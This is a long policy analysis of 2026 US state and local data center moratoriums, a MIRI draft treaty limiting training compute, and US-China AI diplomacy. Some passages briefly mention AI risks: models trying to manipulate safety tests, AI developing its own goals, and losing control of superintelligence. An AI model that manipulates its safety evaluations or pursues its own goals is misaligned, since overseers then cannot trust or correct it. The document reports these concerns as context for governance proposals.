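States began restricting data centers months before Congress passed its cost rules, and those rules let states be stricter. Many opponents of data centers want states to keep that freedom. They think states, counties and towns should be able to refuse a data center, accept it or negotiate its terms, regardless of how much computing power federal officials think the country needs.

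### The case for local control

The people who live near a data center bear most of the harm, so they have a strong claim to decide whether the benefits are worth it. They also know things a federal agency would have to learn, such as which wells run low in August. A county with plenty of water and an empty industrial park may want the tax revenue that a county in drought would turn down, so a single federal rule would be wrong for one of them.

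Residents can also reach a town board far more easily than Congress. More than 350 people came to a monthly town board meeting in upstate New York to oppose a 300 MW data center, and the board unanimously approved a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy center. Texans often lack that option because Texas counties have almost no zoning power. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the Texas governorship in November, complained that data centers were "guzzling up all our water" while "the people have no say" (quoted in Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

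States have also acted faster than Congress. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order on August 18, 2026, that requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and to win local approval before they receive state permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Pennsylvania's budget set a fine of $10,000 a day for data centers that fail to file required reports, according to EUCI, while the federal reporting bill specifies no amount. On September 21, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed seven bills, most of which take effect in January, on data centers' reporting, water use, environmental review and electricity costs, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026).

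Other states have struggled to pass data center laws. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April over its effect on a $550 million redevelopment project. In Illinois, talks on a 638-page data center bill broke down during the legislature's fall session. The House sponsor told reporters that "everything" remained to be settled, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

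Local control also doesn't settle whether the state or the town should prevail when they disagree. Pennsylvania gives the town a veto, while West Virginia has taken that power away for projects the state certifies. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York initially wanted to leave the matter to municipalities, but in July she decided that the state should "take control."

### The Texas directives

Texas has more data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is due to take place there. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development." During 2026, as he ran for reelection, he issued four directives that pushed the other way, according to the National Law Review (2026) and Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*:

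- On June 10, he told the state's Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main state grid, to review data centers' effects on the grid and on household bills. He also wanted data centers to pay for all the electric infrastructure they need.
- On August 3, he paused new data center connections to the ERCOT grid until the two bodies had audited the projects waiting to join.
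- On September 14, he told the Texas Water Development Board to enforce the state's rules on reporting water use and to audit data centers' consumption.
- On September 21, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits to data center projects until the audits were finished.

The utility commission's chair replied to the June directive by asking the legislature for more authority over the industry. That request suggests that a governor's letters can more easily delay projects than impose permanent conditions on them.

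The August audit covered each developer's financing and tax breaks, expected power use, water use, protections for neighbors, and owners, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*. By then, large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90 percent of that was for data centers.

Texas had only 6.5 GW of data center capacity under construction, according to EUCI, so the requests came to about 65 times what companies were building. Developers often apply in several places before they choose one, and many never find the money or the customers. The queue shows why officials felt overwhelmed, but it is a very poor measure of how much construction the pause delayed.

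WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) identified two large gaps in the August pause. A data center with its own power plant doesn't need a grid connection, and ERCOT doesn't serve all of Texas. El Paso, where companies have developed several large data centers, is outside ERCOT's territory.

The September directive narrowed both gaps, because a gas-fired site needs an air permit from the state wherever it is. But at first an automated system kept issuing construction permits for about a month, and 17 data centers received them, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). The environmental commission suspended those permits, shut down its electronic filing system and made developers apply on paper.

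### The Texas audit and the next governor

Abbott lost to Hinojosa on November 3. Ten days later his office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the commission resumed issuing environmental permits on November 16, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. The halt on permits had lasted eight weeks.

One of the first approvals was an air permit for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans at Starbase, near the Mexican border. Its 35 gas turbines would generate about 750 MW on site. The August pause on grid connections would not have stopped a project like this, but the September halt on permits covered it.

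ERCOT had finished collecting answers but had not completed the audit. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93 percent of the 465 projects ERCOT asked had responded. Among medium-sized projects, 63 percent could not say whether they would supply their own power and 70 percent could not answer questions about their effects on the community, according to Head Topics' *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*. ERCOT plans to report in full on December 10, and the utility commission will discuss the findings on December 17. Under Abbott's August directive, the pause on grid connections lasts until the audit is complete.

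Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised a moratorium on all data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections. She wants developers to hire union workers and stop using nondisclosure agreements, and communities to have the power to approve projects. However, she has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Developers therefore have nine weeks to get permits between the restart of permitting and her inauguration. That is longer than the halt itself, so Abbott's halt may end up delaying very little.

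The length of Hinojosa's moratorium will depend on the legislature, which meets for 140 days from January 12. Senator Charles Perry has filed a bill on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks, and a majority of the state senate has signed on as authors. The bill would take effect on September 1. The moratorium might last about four months if it ended when the bill passed, but would last more than seven if it ended when the bill took effect.

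CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reports that the investment bank TD Cowen expects the late rush of permits to lead Hinojosa's supporters to demand a firmer stand and to make an early deal with developers less likely.

### New York's order and New York's bill

Reports conflict on whether New York has a statewide moratorium because two measures are called that. One is an executive order in force since July 14, 2026, and the other is a stricter bill that the legislature passed in June. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by November 23 and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

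The table draws on the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) and, for the order, on an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Awaiting Hochul's decision |
| Size of data center | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
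| What stops | Discretionary permits from the state environmental department | All new permits and approvals from the same department |
| Duration | Until the state finishes an environmental study; announced as up to one year | One year |
| Main exemptions | Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Public research sites, sites already under construction, and renewals or changes of existing permits |
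| Town and county permits | Continue | Continue |

Neither measure bans construction outright. Under the order, a 200 MW project that already has its state permits, or needs none, could go ahead if local officials agreed. Reason's headline, *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), therefore overstates the order. However, most very large sites probably need at least one state permit for their generators, stormwater or wetlands.

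The order sets no deadline for the environmental study, so the pause could outlast the year Hochul announced. The bill's moratorium would end after one year, but the state would have 18 months to finish its report on data centers' effects. If the law took effect at once, officials could resume issuing permits six months before they had the findings. The bill's other provisions would outlast the moratorium. A developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before receiving a state permit, and utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate rate class that bears the full cost of serving them.

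Hochul had rejected a "flat-out moratorium" as recently as May. The technology trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, complained in July that 12 months was far too long. By October the group preferred her order to the bill, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). That preference makes sense because the order does not cover sites between 20 and 50 MW and Hochul is free to end it.

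The pause affects a lot of planned capacity. The bill's sponsor counted 28 large data centers waiting to connect to New York's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 MW (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). Davis Wright Tremaine puts the pending requests above 12 GW. The order probably delays a 500 MW data center in Genesee County, in western New York.

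Local officials can still scrutinize smaller projects. In Orangetown, north of New York City, DataBank wants to add 15 MW to a site that would remain below the order's threshold. The town's planning board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the expansion, according to the Rockland County Business Journal (2026).

### Moratoriums, ballot measures and polls

No official body publishes a running count of local moratoriums, and unofficial counts differ. Sanders's office counted more than 100 by March 2026. In June, Reader Supported News' *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers* cited a hedge fund's database that listed Tulsa, New Orleans, Birmingham and dozens of other places. The trend is clearer at the state level. By late October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a moratorium or a ban, according to the National Conference of State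 Legislatures, up from at least 11 in March.

New Mexico shows how quickly politicians' opinions have changed. When four Democratic legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival." By December, several leading Democrats supported the idea, and Governor-elect Deb Haaland had pledged to pause large new projects on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Lawmakers are discussing a pause of perhaps 18 months. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original four, worries that colleagues who helped bring a 1,400-acre AI campus to the state now support a moratorium so they can weaken the rules that follow it.

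The incoming governor of Georgia also plans a pause, and Ohio's has called for one, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*.

Voters have been even more hostile than legislators. In Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, 88 percent approved a permanent ban on data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. The places that voted for restrictions in November are not a random sample, since people rarely organize a vote where nobody objects. But a national Gallup poll in March found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities.

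A Siena University poll in August found that New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one. In September, 63 percent told Siena they would not want a data center near their part of the state even after the moratorium expired. Better rules may therefore not win these voters over, which is a problem for politicians who describe a pause as time to write those rules.

Opposition to data centers is broad, but for most people they aren't the main issue. In an October Quinnipiac University poll, only 2 percent of likely New York voters named AI data centers as the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22 percent for the economy and 19 percent for the cost of living. A politician who allows a data center may lose some votes over it, but would probably lose more over higher electricity bills.

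The Institute for Energy Research, a group that favors fossil fuels, argues that China is stirring up this opposition. It cites 200 accounts with links to China that the social network X found posting about American AI and energy policy, and Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to make comic strips blaming data centers for higher bills. This is evidence that someone in China wants to encourage the opposition, but not that these posts created it, and the town board meeting in upstate New York alone drew more people than the number of accounts X found.

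### Blocked, delayed or moved

The largest estimate of blocked capacity is 38 GW, which is worth about $380 billion and is nearly twice the total power of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's dataset. It comes from the investment research firm Bernstein Research, as reported by the blog Live in the Future in *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*. But the estimate covers plans that opposition has frozen, and companies never carry out many of their plans. Data center requests in the Texas queue alone total 11 times that capacity.

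It would be more important to know how many frozen projects were abandoned, how many were only delayed and how many moved elsewhere, but there seems to be no systematic count. Outcomes vary among the known cases. The Boulder City developer gave up on city land but pursued the same project on the federal parcel next door, SpaceX received its Texas permit soon after the halt ended, and the Genesee County project is still undecided.

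The effect of a state moratorium on national construction depends on how much of the building moves to other states. As a rough calculation, suppose Texas accounts for a quarter of the country's planned construction and stops all of it for a year. The national total would fall by 25 percent if none of it moved, but by only about 8 percent if companies moved two-thirds of it. Hinojosa's moratorium would probably reduce construction by less than either figure, because projects that already have approval could continue.

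Moving also takes time, because a developer that leaves one county has to find land and apply for permits again, and may join the back of another utility's queue. Local refusals can therefore slow the national buildout even if no project is cancelled. The effect would be much stronger if Texas, New York, New Mexico, Georgia and Ohio all had pauses at the same time in 2027, since developers would have fewer places to go. But states that stayed open could then demand more from developers, and some would see a chance to attract investment.

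### What local control can do about AI itself

State and local officials mostly judge a data center by its water use, power use and noise. Abbott's audit included no questions for developers about their chips or the models they would train. New York's proposed environmental report would cover farmland, electronic waste and the temperature of discharged water, among many other subjects, but not AI safety. A developer could satisfy all these reviews regardless of what model it planned to train.

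The best argument for local control is that the people who bear the effects of a data center should decide whether to allow it. That supports letting a county judge noise, but not the risk that a model trained there might help someone build a biological weapon. People in other states and abroad would bear that risk too, and they have no vote in the county. Refusing the data center also would not protect the county if the company trained the same model somewhere else.

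States can do more by regulating AI companies directly. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in 2025, addresses the transparency of AI developers. In July 2026 she announced a new state office to begin carrying out the act, including a way for developers to report serious safety incidents (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). In September she also announced safety and incident-reporting requirements for data center developers and operators (Hallum, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, 2026). These measures address the danger more directly than a limit on megawatts, but they are the kind of state law that the White House wants Congress to override. Hochul is also cautious about such measures. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about inaccurate answers, partly because she thought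 it might violate free-speech protections.

State reporting laws could also help a future regulator find large clusters of chips. One of California's new laws requires data centers to report their electrical capacity and power usage effectiveness, which is total facility power divided by IT power. A 100 MW site with a ratio of 1.25, for example, has about 80 MW of computing hardware. As under the federal reporting bill, an inspector would still need to find out what type of chip the site uses.

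State-by-state pauses would help little in negotiations with China. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so no governor could offer to keep a moratorium in exchange for Chinese limits. A state can also end a pause within months, as China would have seen when Texas halted environmental permits in September and resumed them in November, after a notice from the governor's office.

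## Limit computing power by international agreement

Some people who fear advanced AI think a limit would do little unless China accepts it too, because a dangerous model could harm Americans wherever a company trained it. Only the federal government can negotiate with China. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote the most detailed draft treaty so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

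Supporters of a shared limit differ on what governments should agree to. Some want a ban on superintelligence. Others want the leading countries to slow down together, and a more cautious group would settle for common rules on a few dangers those countries already recognize.

### The case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and form a group of countries that do the same. The group would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build it. Engineers cannot fully explain how the AI systems they train work, and Miotti concludes that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people. Even if one company found a way, a less careful rival could go ahead without using it.

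Miotti does not ask for a halt to data center construction. Data centers matter to the argument because they are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. But Miotti expects algorithms and chips to improve so much that monitoring could become impossible, perhaps within a few years.

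In the fall of 2025, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, all called for a prohibition. They represent an unusually broad range of opinion, but all three had already left office, and signing a statement is much easier than letting Chinese inspectors into an American data center.

Miotti compares the task to nuclear nonproliferation and notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar record would not be enough if, as Scher and colleagues argue, even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many.

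### Limits on training

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for that before a model exists, so the draft limits the computing power used in training. The last two columns of the table show how long a small cluster and Amazon's New Carlisle data center would take to do the same amount of work at full speed. Real training would take two or three times as long.

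| Operations used in training (FLOP) | Rule | 16 H100 chips | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 12 seconds |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance approval and monitoring | A week to two years | 12 seconds to 20 minutes |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | More than two years | More than 20 minutes |

The treaty would ban training runs starting at about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs in 2025. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit. Casar's bill in Congress would pause work only on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

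Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of them. Governments could not scrap existing AI models so easily, because anyone can download many of them. The draft would let people keep using those models but ban further training beyond 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

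For a training run in the middle range, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing it needed. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a model much smaller than today's leading ones. The inspectors would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical staff could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, sometimes even for runs above the size at which training is banned.

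The draft would also prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing a model needs. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold cut each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using only 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The research ban may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a few researchers can keep a new algorithm entirely in their heads.

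### What would happen to data centers

Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals but many universities and small companies. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building, or one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, would exceed the threshold.

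The threshold is low because a cheater might combine many small clusters. The draft therefore counts chips together if they are in the same place, work on the same task or are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. It also limits their total memory, which makes it harder to spread one training run across several hidden sites.

Each government would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to do three things:

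- find every cluster above the threshold in its territory;
- move those chips into declared facilities;
- give the treaty's technical staff a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers.

It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors might also require each facility to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. The United States has no national chip register, and 120 days seems far too short to create one. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centers are but are less likely to know about a startup with three servers in a rented office.

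None of these rules would close New Carlisle or stop Amazon from building another site like it. A declared data center could keep running existing models for customers while inspectors monitored its chip use. Companies would probably plan fewer giant sites because they could not train larger models there, but growing demand for existing AI services might justify some new ones.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop new construction but let the owners of existing data centers train any model they liked. The treaty would instead restrict training, while allowing existing data centers to remain and more to be built. Training at New Carlisle could break the law within an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing. Counting them every few months would miss a violation.

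### Who would run the treaty

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other countries. The council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint a director-general to lead a technical body. In an emergency the director-general could change the training limits or the cluster threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

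Each council member would have a veto over the technical body, and the council could act only by consensus. Neither the United States nor China is likely to join on other terms. But the council would have to approve surprise inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of a data center on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country keep using its own satellites and intelligence services.

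Taiwan is a separate difficulty, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China would not accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Countries that refuse to join

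Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger steps to disrupt the project. The draft requires members to help with reasonable efforts to stop outsiders, or at least not to obstruct those efforts.

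Denying chips would work only while a few companies control their production. It would also require the treaty's members to tell other countries that they may not own a common kind of computer. Many governments might accept this if they shared MIRI's fears. Others would see two powerful countries using safety as a reason to keep a valuable technology for themselves.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks for members as well. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could expose secrets, some of the treaty's powers could help authoritarian governments, and the restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues also accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this, and they propose starting with smaller steps to share information and build confidence.

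Waiting has made the draft harder to apply. Scher and colleagues focused on training because they hoped governments would act before anyone built a model that was dangerous merely to run. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, according to Persuasion. A limit on future training would not restrain such a model. Governments would also need to control how people use existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

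### Slowing down together

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "pacing the frontier" in an essay that month. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes the three stages of his plan: action inside AI companies, coordination among companies and governments, and finally a global arrangement that includes China. Amodei would also place independent evaluators inside the companies.

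Amodei called the possibility that China would not honor a slowdown the "toughest aspect of our situation," Common Dreams reported. He proposes, among other things, keeping democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible so that democracies have time to slow down safely. A large lead would make a pause less risky for the United States, but China has little reason to help preserve it. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt efforts to govern AI. The MIRI draft would apply the same training limit to both countries, which makes it easier to present as a fair bargain but would also make it harder to win support for in Washington.

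Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments should agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit on AI development. Wagman's examples of warning signs include AI systems doing more of the research that produces their successors, models trying harder to manipulate safety tests, rapid progress in biological or cyber capabilities, and sudden increases in the use of computing power.

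This approach asks neither country to give anything up immediately. Data centers would also be useful evidence, since a very large new cluster is easier to notice from outside than a change in a company's research methods. But most of the other signs would be visible only inside the company. Each government would have a reason to interpret an ambiguous sign in favor of its own developers, and the agreement would fail if the governments argued for six months about whether the sign had appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect checks are impossible and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying makes more sense.

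The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, also saw time as the main benefit of talks. Before the September summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, it argued that controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or capital. Its recommendations included a joint statement by the two presidents on the subject.

### Common rules for a few dangers

Others think even a coordinated slowdown is too ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that officials and technical experts exchange good safety practices without negotiating an agreement. The talks would cover cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons and unreliable systems. The United States would refuse to discuss its export controls on chips, the part of computing policy that China most wants to change.

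In September 2026, the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai give an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have organized since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

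Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An automated attack might be a malfunction, but the country under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it. Jiang proposed forbidding AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and health care, a shared definition of "meaningful human control," and a military hotline for AI incidents.

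The differences from MIRI's draft are large:

| | MIRI draft | Sisson and Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Superintelligence | AI starting or worsening a war |
| What it would restrict | Training, clusters of chips and research | Military decisions and attacks |
| Effect on commercial data centers | Registration and constant monitoring | No limit on their size or computing power |
| Countries involved | As many as possible | The United States and China |

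The expert proposals have a much better chance of success because Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could also prevent a catastrophe without slowing either country's AI industry. But calls to a hotline might go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, recalled that Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Junior officers in China have little freedom to speak before their leaders decide what to say, which could take days.

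### What Trump and Xi have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. They scheduled the next exchange for November. Trump also persuaded Xi to discuss the technology as "super intelligence," a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House's use of the term is unrelated to a ban on AI smarter than people.

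Trump ruled out slowing AI development. Before the summit, he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he told reporters afterward that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to share technology that might reduce it.

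Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China. The next day Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

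The two presidents have therefore moved toward Sisson and Jiang's proposals. They have announced no limits on chips, training or data centers, and no inspections. An incident channel might help them deal with an accident involving a model at an American data center, but it would not affect whether a company could build the data center.

### China's position

Chinese leaders have supported international rules for AI, at least in general terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 against "reckless competition" and offered to discuss "robust rules" through the United Nations. Xi Jinping spoke of the danger of losing control of AI in June 2026, and a month later called on countries to keep AI under human control. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that rapidly improving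 AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival.

None of this is support for a compute limit. jacquesthibs points out that *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told CBS News that China's government had rejected a slower pace as an American attempt to preserve its dominance. In September China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to "monopolize computing power," according to Common Dreams.

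That accusation suggests that China would find it hardest to accept a freeze on each country's total computing power, which would make America's large lead permanent. A single limit on the size of training runs, as in MIRI's draft, would offer China much more, because the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models. China would still have to open its data centers to American inspectors, and its leaders have said nothing publicly to suggest that they would allow this.

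The United States and China are also building rival institutions. China has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to CISS, the security studies center at China's Tsinghua University, some American policy experts see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply of chips and other AI technology. Washington and Beijing would have to overcome that suspicion before either could ask other countries to join an agreement between them.

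### Calls for a treaty from Washington and London

Shortly before the September summit, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He compared it to the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in 1987. His bill in Congress, by contrast, would halt data center construction. He has not published treaty text showing how the two would work together, such as whether a company could resume building once China accepted the same limits.

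Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, called a deal between Washington and Beijing on AI "next to impossible" because both consider AI central to their national security. Common Dreams reported his view before the September summit, and the presidents have since agreed on narrow matters. A limit on computing power would require much larger concessions, because each government would have to restrict companies that it expects to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

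Britain has proposed a broader but less strict agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These subjects do not include a cap on chips or data centers, although independent checks could eventually involve inspecting the places where companies train models.

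The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Burnham could propose the idea to both there. Trump may still reject it, since he has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as VOA reported from the Shenzhen summit. Burnham might persuade him to support a statement about human control, which Trump has already accepted for military decisions, but it would be much harder to persuade him to accept independent checks on American AI companies.

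## Does limiting buildings limit dangerous AI?

A halt to data center construction would probably slow the development of dangerous AI but not stop it. Existing data centers can train hundreds of models the size of today's best, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. Supporters of a treaty therefore want to limit the computing that companies do inside data centers, while supporters of the moratorium bill want to limit the buildings themselves.

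### From a building to a model

A building contributes to a dangerous model only through several steps. It needs power, the power has to run AI chips, the chips have to do the arithmetic of training, and the arithmetic has to produce a capable model. A company can improve the result at every step without putting up another building:

- It can bring more power into an existing building and replace ordinary racks with AI racks.
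- It can buy chips that do more arithmetic per watt.
- It can keep its chips busier. During training they typically reach about 40 percent of their maximum speed, partly because they wait for data from one another.
- It can use better algorithms and training data, so the same arithmetic yields a more capable model.

Each step up in AI capability also takes several times as much computing power as the one before, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. A company that lost half its chips would therefore lose much less than half its progress.

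### What 20 megawatts can train

The hardware test in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill starts at 20 MW, which is enough power to train a very large model. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 20 MW can power about 14,000 of them. With New Carlisle's less efficient hardware, the number would be about 12,000. Each H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the site would perform about 5.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, or 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> a year. It could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than seven months.

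With the newer hardware in Colossus 2, the same 20 MW site would have the computing power of about 18,000 H100s. The table applies the 40 percent rate to both versions of the site and to two of the largest existing data centers.

| Site | Equivalent in H100 chips | Operations per year | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW of H100s | 14,000 | 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.7 months |
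| 20 MW of Colossus 2's hardware | 18,000 | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.3 months |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.6 days |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those models included some of the most capable in the world, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations no longer seems a reasonable dividing line between the most advanced models and the rest. A site with less than a fiftieth of New Carlisle's power could therefore carry out the final training run for a leading model in about half a year.

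A limit on large sites would matter more for much larger runs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At 1.4 kW each, they would need 280 MW. A 20 MW site filled with H100s would take more than five years to complete the same run, while New Carlisle could do it in about five weeks.

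Developing a model also takes far more computing than the final training run. Companies use chips to test ideas, generate training data and run experiments that fail. A firm with only a 20 MW site could repeat someone else's training method, but it would struggle to develop a better one.

### How fast chips and algorithms improve

The performance of computing hardware has historically doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. Companies get this gain only when they replace their chips, which the moratorium bill would forbid at existing AI data centers. Replacement is slow even without a ban. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that companies will not install most units of a chip system announced for 2027 until 2029.

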